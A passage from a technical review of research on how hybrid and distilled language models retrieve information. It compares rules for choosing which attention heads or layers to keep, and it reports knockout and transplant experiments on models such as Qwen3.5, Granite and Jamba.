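Tan and colleagues converted the model five times, keeping a quarter of its heads each time and changing only the rule for choosing them. They ran the converted models on needle tests from RULER, a collection of long-context tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Long" means 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, which the original model can handle, and "very long" means 64,000 to 256,000. In the harder version, the text contains several needles and the model has to return the right one.

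| Rule for keeping heads | One needle, long | One needle, very long | Several, long | Several, very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 27.4 | 13.7 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 | 17.4 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Top-ranked within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 16.0 |
| Top-ranked across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 |

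The ranking clearly helps, but much of the benefit comes from using it to decide how many heads each layer keeps. When every layer keeps the same number, choosing each layer's best heads instead of random ones improves results on long texts by 4 and 7 points and makes no real difference on very long texts. Also using the ranking to distribute heads across layers adds 16 points for one needle on very long texts and 10 for several. As with Llama-3.2-1B, the comparison lacks a student that has the same number of heads in each layer as the best student but with the heads chosen at random.

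Tests with fewer full-attention heads give a clearer reason to be cautious about the ranking. Tan and colleagues reduced the share of these heads to 12.5% and 10%, and also tried requiring at least one in every layer.

| Heads kept | Rule | One needle, long | One needle, very long | Several, long | Several, very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | ranking only | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
| 25% | one per layer | 96.3 | 83.9 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
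| 12.5% | ranking only | 81.4 | 58.1 | 17.9 | 18.7 |
| 12.5% | one per layer | 88.7 | 81.0 | 26.7 | 22.9 |
| 10% | ranking only | 89.1 | 60.6 | 18.7 | 14.5 |
| 10% | one per layer | 90.1 | 72.7 | 21.1 | 18.6 |

A budget of 10% is about 45 heads, enough for all 29 that the retrieval test marks as critical. Yet accuracy at retrieving several needles from long texts falls by half. Tan and colleagues suggest that the importance scores may be incomplete, or that the architecture and training can't yet make full use of so few heads.

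The one-per-layer rule shows that a head's rank isn't a reliable measure of its value to the student. The rule replaces some higher-ranked heads with lower-ranked ones in layers that would otherwise have no attention. At a budget of 12.5%, this raises accuracy on very long texts from 58.1% to 81.0%. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With the ranking alone, for example, the student with 10% of its heads scores almost 8 points higher on one needle than the student with 12.5%.

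These results look much worse than those for Llama-3.2-1B, which kept most of its retrieval ability with 2% of its heads. But the tests here use far longer texts, and these students trained on 2.3 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, so the two studies don't show which ranking is better.

Tan and colleagues checked their ranking by removing heads from the original transformer. Removing only the top few, about 1% of the total, made needle retrieval collapse, while removing random heads did much less harm. They don't report repeating this test on a converted model, so HydraHead is evidence about which heads are worth keeping but not about whether they stay critical after conversion.

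Repeating it would be especially useful because the conversion changes how the kept heads work. It removes their positional encoding, which a head uses to measure the distance between two tokens, and adds it to the recurrent heads. In a student with the same positions kept in every layer, removing the encoding from the attention heads and adjusting their scale improved single-needle accuracy from 35.3% to 64.7%. A head that found the preceding token by position in the teacher would have to work differently in the student, or a recurrent head would have to do that step instead.

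### Scoring a layer by a short training run

All the rankings so far measure what the original model loses when a head's output changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, measure what a converted model gains from keeping an attention layer. They first convert the whole transformer to linear attention, using 100 million tokens to match the original model's hidden states and 600 million to match its predictions. Then they restore one of the original attention layers, train the model again, and measure how closely its predictions match the original model's. They repeat this for every layer, keep the layers that gave the closest match, and train the final hybrid.

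Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_w p_T(w)\log\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. It is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives 84 a probability of 0.9 and 50 a probability of 0.1, a student that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37. A student that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04. A layer's score is the average divergence that remains after its training run, with a minus sign, so that a higher score is better.

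The method resembles the swap-back test with training added, but it uses ordinary text instead of a benchmark. Ordinary text can identify layers for retrieval perhaps because many of the fully linear student's remaining errors come from tokens that require looking something up. The student already imitates its teacher well in most other respects.

### Importance against replaceability

The two approaches answer different questions. A knockout measures the importance of a head or layer $u$, meaning how much worse the teacher does without it. A conversion replaces $u$ with something else and trains the result. Let $M$ be a model's score on some test. If $\text{train}(\mathcal K)$ is the student that keeps attention only in the set $\mathcal K$, the value of also keeping $u$ is

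$$\text{value}(u\mid \mathcal K)=M(\text{train}(\mathcal K\cup\{u\}))-M(\text{train}(\mathcal K))$$

This is small if $u$ is replaceable, even if $u$ was important in the teacher. It also depends on what else the student keeps. Ideally, an engineer would compare complete sets, and *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) defines the task as finding the set of a given size that performs best after recovery training. But there are about 1.2 million ways to keep seven of 28 layers, so Li and colleagues start from $\mathcal K=\varnothing$ and add one layer.

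The first layers illustrate the difference. Li and colleagues also ranked layers by knockout, skipping each layer's attention in the teacher and measuring how much key-value retrieval suffered. In Qwen2.5-3B, layer 1 came first of 36 by knockout and last by KL score. In Llama-3.2-3B, layer 0 came first of 28 by knockout and 26th by KL score. Six other knockout measures, including general prediction error, ranked layer 0 first in both models. Very early attention probably does local work that everything later depends on, such as combining the pieces of a word. Removing that attention breaks the model, but a recurrent layer can learn to do the same work. The hybrids that Zeng and colleagues studied fit this explanation, since their retrieval depends heavily on an early layer that uses linear attention.

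Conversely, removing a layer that has good backups does little damage, but a conversion may replace the backups too, and the student then needs the layer.

The next table gives the students' RULER scores, in percent, under different rules for choosing the attention layers. The column headings give the share of layers kept. The teachers score 89.3% (Llama) and 91.7% (Qwen), and students without any attention layers score 4.3% and 12.4%.

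| Rule for keeping layers | Llama-3.2-3B, 12.5% | Llama-3.2-3B, 25% | Qwen2.5-3B, 12.5% | Qwen2.5-3B, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score, restoring one layer | 57.3 | 75.4 | 66.2 | 86.3 |
| KL score, converting layers one by one | 30.8 | 49.5 | 58.0 | 82.6 |
| Knockout, key-value retrieval | 20.3 | 60.5 | 25.4 | 75.4 |
| Knockout, adding up looked-up values | 36.8 | 59.0 | 54.2 | 63.9 |
| Knockout, several lookups in a row | 46.2 | 55.1 | 43.7 | 71.6 |
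| Even spacing | 45.9 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 69.0 |

Restoring one layer at a time gives the best result in every column here. (Averaging the two KL-based rankings did even better for Qwen at 12.5%, with 70.8%.) Converting layers one by one from the full transformer works much less well for Llama, even though it also includes training. This is probably because the remaining attention layers compensate for the one that changed.

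Choosing layers by key-value knockouts did worse than spacing them evenly at the smaller budget and better at the larger one. This may be because the larger budget added layers that rank high by KL score. In Llama, these include layers 8 and 14, the top two. In Qwen, they include layer 20, which ranks first, and layers 5 and 17, which are also in the top nine. At the smaller budget, two of the five layers chosen by knockouts in Qwen were layers 0 and 1.

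### A head ranking that agrees with the KL scores

Li and colleagues' result for Llama-3.2-3B conflicts with the head ranking that Bick and colleagues published for the same model. But Li and colleagues removed the attention of whole layers, so the comparison does not show that rankings of single heads by ablation are poor guides to conversion.

The five top-ranked heads are all in layers 12 to 15. The seven best layers by KL score are those four and layers 2, 5 and 8. These seven layers contain 12 of the top 20 heads, while seven layers chosen at random would contain about five. So ranking heads by removing them one at a time from the teacher, with no training, finds many of the layers most worth keeping in a student.

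The layer knockouts ranked layers 12, 13 and 15 among the last four. This is hard to reconcile with the head knockouts, where removing a single head from layer 12 cut accuracy on dictionary lookup by about half. Li and colleagues publish the ranking but not the accuracies behind it. Perhaps their version of the test was so hard that removing almost any layer brought accuracy close to zero, in which case the order would be mostly chance. Or the model may have relied on different heads for their prompts.

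A fair comparison would mean selecting seven layers from the head ranking, for example by summing the importance scores of each layer's heads, and training a student with the same recipe. If the student came close to 75%, engineers could skip most of the training runs. Li and colleagues also suggest extending their method to single heads. Researchers could then compare importance and replaceability head by head, though the 672 training runs would take a lot of compute.

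### When the replacement changes

How well a layer can be replaced should depend on what replaces it. The students in the table use Gated DeltaNet, so Li and colleagues repeated the selection with gated linear attention (GLA), which updates its memory by a simpler rule. At a budget of 25%, the two selections shared roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their layers.

GLA students did better with the layers selected using Gated DeltaNet than with those selected using GLA, scoring 69.3% instead of 65.0% for Llama and 84.1% instead of 69.2% for Qwen. The selection score therefore seems to measure a property of the teacher that holds for both replacements, and to measure it better when the stronger replacement is used. The Qwen results also show that swapping about three of nine layers can change performance by 15 points.

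The replacement can matter much more than that. Two of the hybrids that Tan and colleagues built for comparison kept full attention in a quarter of the layers, chosen by the same published selection. The student scored 85.0% on single needles in very long texts when the other layers used lightning attention, a simpler form of linear attention, but only 7.0% when they used Gated DeltaNet. How much a set of attention layers can preserve evidently depends on what replaces the other layers, so a ranking of the teacher's parts alone can't determine it.

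### Other ways to choose

SMART, from Yang and colleagues' 2025 work on Zebra-Llama, also measures conversions directly. It scores layers by how much restoring them reduces the KL divergence, but reserves some places for layers near the input and output and spaces the rest almost evenly. In tests by Li and colleagues, it scored 62.7% for Llama and 64.0% for Qwen at a budget of 25%, well below choosing layers by the KL score alone. The margin was smaller in other Qwen sizes, at 3 points for 1.5 billion parameters and 4 points for 7 billion.

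PostNAS, which Gu and colleagues developed for Jet-Nemotron in 2025, comes closest to comparing complete sets of attention layers. It trains one large network that can run with many different combinations of these layers, then searches for the combination that does best on a chosen task. This takes 50 billion training tokens. Li and colleagues report that their own selection takes 5 to 6 billion, though 36 runs of 600 million tokens would take almost 22 billion. Shorter runs could explain much of the difference, since the selected layers had nearly settled after 27% to 42% of the training.

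Adding up the results for single layers can still miss the effects of combining them. The best nine layers in Qwen2.5-3B by KL score include layers 19 to 22 and layers 32 and 33. When Li and colleagues added a penalty for choosing layers close together, in case neighbors duplicate each other, RULER accuracy fell from 87.1% to between 82.4% and 85.1%. Neighboring attention layers seem to be useful together, which would make sense if one layer gathers information and the next selects from it.

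In HydraHead, by contrast, spreading attention out helped. But the one-per-layer rule moved only some of the heads and left the rest where the ranking had put them, while the penalty broke up groups of complete layers. Both results could be true of the same model if retrieval needs attention concentrated in a few layers and a little in the others. The four-layer hybrids of Llama-3.2-1B can't test this, because keeping whole layers uses up the budget and leaves some layers with no attention.

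## Models trained as hybrids

A hybrid trained from scratch has never had a full set of attention heads. Its developers choose where to put the attention layers, and training determines which layers do the retrieval. The Zamba2 knockouts showed that one such family relies heavily on its attention heads. Experiments on other families have led to the seemingly incompatible claims that retrieval depends only on attention and that recurrent layers determine what the model retrieves.

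### Switching off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, switched off all the attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B, a Google model with two recurrent layers for every attention layer. The model then failed completely on a needle-in-a-haystack test, although the general quality of its text fell only modestly. It retrieved almost as well as the intact model when two of the ten heads in each attention layer were left on.

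Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended the test to RecurrentGemma-9B and to Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has 51 billion parameters and four attention layers among 32. They used 100 needle prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. At each step they computed the entropy of every head's attention weights,

$$H_h=-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log_2\alpha_{ij}$$

and kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy in each layer. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, while a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10. The method therefore keeps the heads with the sharpest focus, and it chooses them again at every step.

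All three models scored zero with no heads left. Jamba kept a perfect score with 27 of its 32 heads per layer. Its score declined slowly as more heads were removed and collapsed at around five, although Michalak and Abreu describe retrieval with five heads per layer, about 15% of the total, as near perfect.

The effect on other tests depended on the task. Jamba's MMLU score fell by about six points with five attention heads per layer and by about 42 with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language-understanding tests, the model did slightly better with no attention heads than with five per layer. Michalak and Abreu take this as a sign that choosing heads by entropy sometimes picks the wrong ones. They don't report a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen heads.

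The five sharpest heads in a layer can change with every token Jamba writes, as the copying heads in Llama-3.1-8B did, so the 15% isn't a fixed set of heads. Over a whole answer, Jamba may use many more than 15% of its heads.

### Does retrieval depend exclusively on attention?

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends "exclusively" on attention layers. To give the recurrent layers a better chance of retrieving information, they repeated the text and the question in the prompt, so the models read the text again after seeing the question. This helps purely recurrent models, but it didn't restore retrieval here.

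That is good evidence that the recurrent layers in these models can't retrieve a needle by themselves, but they may still contribute to retrieval. If attention does the lookup but a recurrent layer has to prepare it, removing attention will also reduce accuracy to zero.

One of their own results suggests that recurrent layers do prepare the lookup. In most runs, they removed heads only while the model wrote its answer. Zani and colleagues had done the same, according to Michalak's *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, the thesis behind the paper. In another test, on RecurrentGemma-2B, they switched off all attention while the model read the prompt and switched it back on for the answer. The model scored 68.8%, compared with 50.3% when unaltered.

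With attention off during reading, only the recurrent layers could move information between the prompt's tokens. They probably supplied the information about preceding tokens that copying usually needs. (Oddly, removing only some of the heads during both reading and writing left this model at about 20%, so the result needs repeating in another model.)

The lookup itself needs precise attention. When Michalak and Abreu spread the attention on the needle evenly across the needle's tokens during generation, the score fell to 3.7%, the same as when they hid the needle completely.

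### Discarding one of the two memories

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) removed stored information instead of disabling layers. After a hybrid had processed a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, they discarded either its KV cache or its recurrent state. The model then processed the question with all its layers active.

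Qwen3.5-4B answered 89% of the questions correctly with only the cache and none with only the recurrent state. All nine hybrids tested scored zero with only the recurrent state and between 64% and 99% with only the cache.

A zero like this can come from a software error. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the next tokens arrive in a batch, and Afendulev and colleagues found this error in one model. They therefore checked that the state changed the model's output before recording any results. The state also clearly carried some information. When the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, Qwen3.5-4B followed it 70% of the time with the state alone and 1% with the cache alone.

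Discarding a memory may put the model in an unnatural condition, so another test used two memories that both came from real text, combining the cache from one context with the recurrent state from a second. In every case, Qwen3.5-4B gave the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar division in Qwen3.5 by removing layers. Attention contributed more to answering questions from a text, and recurrent layers more to predicting ordinary text.

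These results show that the dictionary's contents reach the answer through the attention cache. The recurrent layers processed the question normally in every condition, so the experiment does not show what they do with it.

### Removing a recurrent block and transplanting its output

Zeng and colleagues studied how recurrent layers process the question in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Their prompts contain eight pairs such as mango=wood and end just before the answer. They focused on Qwen3.5-9B, whose 32 layers form eight blocks, each with three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer.

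They first cut layers from the end of the model, as Bick and colleagues had done with Llama. Retrieval stayed at chance in every version that ended before layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader, and rose sharply once that layer was included. In the intact model, layer 19 puts 83% of its attention from the last position on the correct entry.

In the removal test, they set the output of one recurrent block to zero at every position and left the MLPs and attention layers in place. In the transplant test, they used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, one about "banana" (the donor) and one about "ginger" (the host). They saved the block's output at the last position of the donor prompt and inserted it at the same position while the model processed the host prompt. If this output determines what the model looks up, the model should answer with banana's value.

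The table gives the results in percent for the two most important blocks.

| Recurrent block | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention on the correct entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (layers 0–2) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Just before the reader (layers 16–18) | 100 | 6 | 99 |

In the block before the reader, replacing the output at one position makes the model answer a different question almost every time, an effect no other block had. The removal test alone would make this block look irrelevant to the answer.

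Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker signal in later recurrent blocks, which also indicates the requested entry. Suppose the block before the reader adds 10 points for "ginger" and the later blocks add 3. If that block is removed, "ginger" still leads by 3, and later attention layers can find the value. If the block is replaced with the one from the other prompt, "banana" gets 10 points against 3 for "ginger". In the model itself, removing the block reduced the right value's lead over a competing value from 23.8 to 11.6 logits.

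Researchers have seen similar compensation in transformers, but here it hides the role of a recurrent block. Ranking this model's parts by how much accuracy drops when each is knocked out would put one of the most influential blocks near the bottom.

### How the block guides the lookup

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the block affects the reader's query or the keys of the dictionary entries, and found that it acts mainly on the query. When they recomputed the query without the block but kept the normal keys, the correct entry received the most attention on only about half the prompts. It received the most attention on every prompt when they recomputed the keys without the block and kept the normal query.

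They then traced where the block gets its information. They ran the two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the block's recurrent state from the "banana" run into the "ginger" run, and let the model process the last token. This redirected 99% of answers, while replacing the block's input at the last position and leaving its state alone redirected none. The recurrent state therefore already encodes which key the question is about by the time the model reaches the last token.

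This largely reconciles the two claims. An attention head looks up the entry and returns its value, while recurrent layers supply the query that selects the entry. Removing attention would then end retrieval, as it did in RecurrentGemma and Jamba. This division of work would also explain why Afendulev and colleagues found the dictionary in the cache, since their models could still form a query from the question.

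The first block's role is much less specific. Removing it raises perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to more than 1,000 even if its MLPs stay, so the model fails at nearly everything. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole block with a linear map that processes each token separately, retrieval accuracy was still 100%, although perplexity rose to 44.7. The block is therefore necessary for retrieval only because later layers need its output in the right form, and it doesn't have to move information between tokens.

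The dictionary was short and all its keys and values were single tokens, which made matched prompts possible. Real documents are rarely formatted this cleanly, and the experiments don't show whether one block would still hold the whole query if the question were several sentences long.

### Transfer between families and changes with scale

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 use different recurrent layers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and their developers trained them independently. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the block before the reader has the same function in both. The models represent text differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps between the models' internal vectors. They then replaced one model's block with the other's, with these maps before and after it, without training either model further.

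Granite4.0-1B had 1% accuracy without the block and 92% with the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in its place. Putting Granite's block into Qwen gave 95%. The linear maps alone didn't produce this accuracy. Replacing Granite's block with just a linear map gave 24%, and inserting Qwen's block with its recurrent outputs zeroed gave 28%. The two families seem to have learned very similar ways of turning a question into a query.

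The transfer was less complete in the larger models. Granite4.0-7B has two important readers, each guided by the block before it, and transplanting only the first block's output changed at most 6% of the answers. Replacing both of Granite's blocks with the one from Qwen3.5-9B gave an accuracy of 94%. Putting Granite's two blocks into Qwen3.5-9B raised accuracy to only 46%, from 35% without any replacement. The intact version used in this test, which ended at layer 19, reached 75%.

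Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six sizes of Qwen3.5. In the two largest models, transplanting any single block did not redirect the answer, so they transplanted several together. The results are in percent.

| Model | Blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
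| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34 | 75 |

The 92% for Qwen3.5-9B matches the average over three prompt formats. Accuracy after removal was 100% in two of them and 76% in the third, which puts each value before its key.

In the models up to 9B, one block guides three successive readers. In the two largest, different blocks guide different readers, which gives retrieval more independent routes. But larger models don't always withstand the removal better. The 35B model, a mixture of experts that uses three billion parameters per token, depends on its blocks much more than the 27B model does. It is the only mixture of experts in the series, so it is too early to attribute the difference to that design.

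### Passing a name from recurrent layers to attention heads

Zeng and colleagues include the key in the question. Kale and colleagues instead ask two-step questions, where the model first has to work out that the ball belongs to Alice. Their experiments on hybrids also show which parts of the model carry Alice's name forward and which use it to find the place.

They copied the internal state at the last token from a donor story into a recipient story in which Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall. Bob's fact had the same line number as Alice's fact in the donor story. A state that held the name would favor the garden, while one that held only the line number would favor the kitchen. Nothing in the donor pointed to the hall, so they used it as a baseline and measured the name's effect as

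$$\kappa=\Delta\ell(\text{garden})-\Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in a candidate's logit caused by the copied state. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, $\kappa$ was largest just before the last attention layer, layer 40, and collapsed across that layer as the answer took over. Attention accounted for 95% of the change from name to answer, although only four of the model's 28 layers that mix information between tokens use attention.

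To find out how the name gets there, they used two donor stories that differed only in the name, Alice or Bob. During the Alice run, they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from the Bob run, then copied the resulting state into the recipient story. In all four hybrids tested, the lookup moved partly from Alice's place to Bob's. As a control, they swapped other recurrent layers, which also promoted Bob's place, in Nemotron-H by almost as much. But swapping those layers left Alice's lookup nearly intact, while swapping the selected ones weakened it. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the attention layer needs the selected outputs to find Alice.

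Kale and colleagues also identified a small group of attention heads that do the lookup. They used activation patching on separate examples to choose eight heads in the relevant layer, then inserted only the changes in those heads' outputs into an unmodified recipient run. This reproduced about 100% of the name's effect in Nemotron-H, 93% to 96% in Nemotron 3 Nano (a larger NVIDIA hybrid), and 69% to 75% in a small Granite model. Granite therefore spreads the lookup over more heads. In all three models, the chosen eight reproduced more of the effect than every random set of eight.

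Holding all the heads in the layer at their original outputs instead removed the effect in Nemotron-H and Granite. In Nano, 36% to 39% of the effect remained because a second attention layer can still use the name. After the first attention layer has used the name, a recurrent layer builds it up again before the second. Recurrence and attention can therefore alternate more than once within a single answer.

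### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Some hybrids also retrieve in the recurrent layers after their last attention layer. Kale and colleagues tested this with two extra stories, identical except that Alice and Bob had swapped places. Both stories asked about Carol's cup, so the swap didn't change the correct answer. The researchers inserted the final recurrent memories from each story into a run that asked about Alice's ball and compared the results. The swap moved the answer toward Alice's new place in four of seven hybrids.

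It seldom changed the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already given the original place a large lead. Leaving out that layer's contribution at the last token raised the share of cases in which the place in the recurrent memory came first by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in Nano. In a further test on two models, the facts were moved to different lines, and the effect followed the name, as expected if the recurrent layer looks up Alice in its memory.

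This doesn't contradict the scores of zero that Afendulev and colleagues measured. They counted only exact answers, and raising a place's chance from 1 in 100 to 2.7 in 100 wouldn't change the model's answer. A model may retrieve some information from recurrent memory but not enough to answer a question from that memory alone.

The choice of models also matters for the claim that only attention performs retrieval. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no retrieval from recurrent memory in Kale and colleagues' test. Its recurrent layers store a vector and update each entry separately, while a Mamba-2 layer stores products of keys and values that it can search with a query. Two of Michalak and Abreu's three models are RecurrentGemmas, so they mainly tested a design with no direct counterpart to this kind of lookup.

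A model's architecture doesn't determine whether it has this kind of retrieval either. Nemotron-H-47B and NVIDIA's Nano-12B-v2, which both have Mamba-2 layers, showed none. In Nemotron-H-8B, the retrieval worked for place names but not for numbers.

### How training divides the work

Attention heads may compete with recurrent layers for the retrieval role during training. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, studied this first in tiny hybrids with two recurrent and two attention layers. The models had to repeat five digits after 64 or 8,192 blanks. The researchers measured each layer's contribution by activation patching between prompts that differed in one digit.

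With equal numbers of short and long gaps, the recurrent layers took over the task. When Shen and colleagues stopped updating those layers partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply. They resumed updating the recurrent layers at step 501. If the freeze had begun before about step 125, the attention layers continued to contribute more than the recurrent layers and the difference grew, but after later freezes the recurrent layers took over again.

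Their explanation is that once one layer predicts the right digit, the others have less error to learn from. The recurrent layers start with settings that favor recent tokens, so they learn short-distance copying first. Training on more examples with long gaps favored attention. These models show that a recurrent layer can learn to retrieve when attention is available, though remembering five digits is a much smaller task than storing a dictionary.

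Shen and colleagues then trained pairs of language models on web text, with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. They trained one model in each pair in the standard way and froze the other's recurrent layers for the first eleventh of the training tokens. Freezing improved results on the RULER long-context tests at all six model sizes. At 510 million parameters, it raised the score from 25.3% to 29.4%, while scores on common-sense tests hardly changed.

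The researchers compared the attention heads in the two 510-million-parameter models by learning gates with DuoAttention's method. Each model has 12 gates, one for each group of four heads that share keys and values. The researchers then restricted more and more groups, starting with the one with the lowest gate, so that they could attend only to the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256, and tested whether the model could still repeat a hidden passkey.

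In the standard model, accuracy fell substantially only when they restricted the last remaining group. In the other model, it fell once they reached the final three. Shen and colleagues conclude that the standard model has one retrieval head and the other has three, counting each group as a head. (They tested eight and ten restricted groups but not nine, so the second model might need four.)

The curves don't quite establish this count of retrieval groups, because other groups may have been able to do the same job before they were restricted. The standard model could have several interchangeable retrieval groups, and the second model could have three that each do part of the job. The gates are better evidence for the conclusion, since they were generally higher in the second model. Restricting only the top group in the standard model would show whether other groups can take over its job.

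Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found less evidence of recurrent layers taking over. They trained small hybrids with equal numbers of full-attention and efficient layers. The efficient layers were either recurrent or limited to a window of recent tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens after training made predictions that need distant text much worse, while limiting the efficient layers had little effect.

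The two studies may have examined different stages of the same process. Qiao and colleagues trained the models in this test on 1,000 tokens per parameter, with half the data from long texts, while Shen and colleagues used about 22 tokens per parameter. Qiao and colleagues found that hybrids with different efficient layers differed most early in training and later reached similar long-context performance. In hybrids with large attention windows, for example, retrieval heads formed late. With much more training, the gap between Shen and colleagues' two methods might shrink too.

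Recall also depends on the position of the attention layers. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* compares 340-million-parameter hybrids with different placements. Some could recall information from the prompt and others couldn't, though their standard language-modeling scores were about the same. A separate analysis of OLMo-Hybrid 7B traced recall to a small set of attention heads. In the eight-layer models of *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the first attention layer did most of the recall, and long runs of recurrent layers added to recall slowly.

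### Why these models cannot show that a head persisted

These hybrids have no teacher, so their heads could not have inherited a role from one. The eight heads in Nemotron-H, for example, learned to look up names in a model that had 24 recurrent layers from the start.

Comparing a hybrid with a separate transformer wouldn't show whether a head keeps its retrieval role when the architecture changes, because the two models' heads don't correspond. Shen and colleagues' two models are more closely matched, with the same architecture, data and random seed. But even if they started from identical weights, no head had a retrieval role at the start to keep. Following one hybrid through training could show when a head takes on the role and whether it keeps that role, but only within a fixed architecture.

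NVIDIA made Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling Nano-12B-v2. Kale and colleagues found retrieval from recurrent memory after the last attention layer in the smaller model but not in its parent. This suggests that where a model retrieves can change when developers shrink and retrain it, even if the general design stays the same. It isn't evidence about whether critical heads stay critical when the architecture changes, because both models are hybrids and the test didn't track attention heads.

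The work on hybrids trained from scratch also suggests a new test for converted models. The Llama-3.2-1B that Bick and colleagues converted depended on a recurrent head in layer 9 as well as on attention heads, though they had expected retrieval to stay in the attention heads, as it does in hybrids trained from scratch. The recurrent head might help form the query for the attention heads in layer 10, as the recurrent blocks in Qwen3.5 do for their readers, rather than gather dictionary entries. To test this, one could copy the head's output at the last position from one prompt into another that differs only in the question. If the answer then matched the first prompt's question, the head would be helping to choose the entry.
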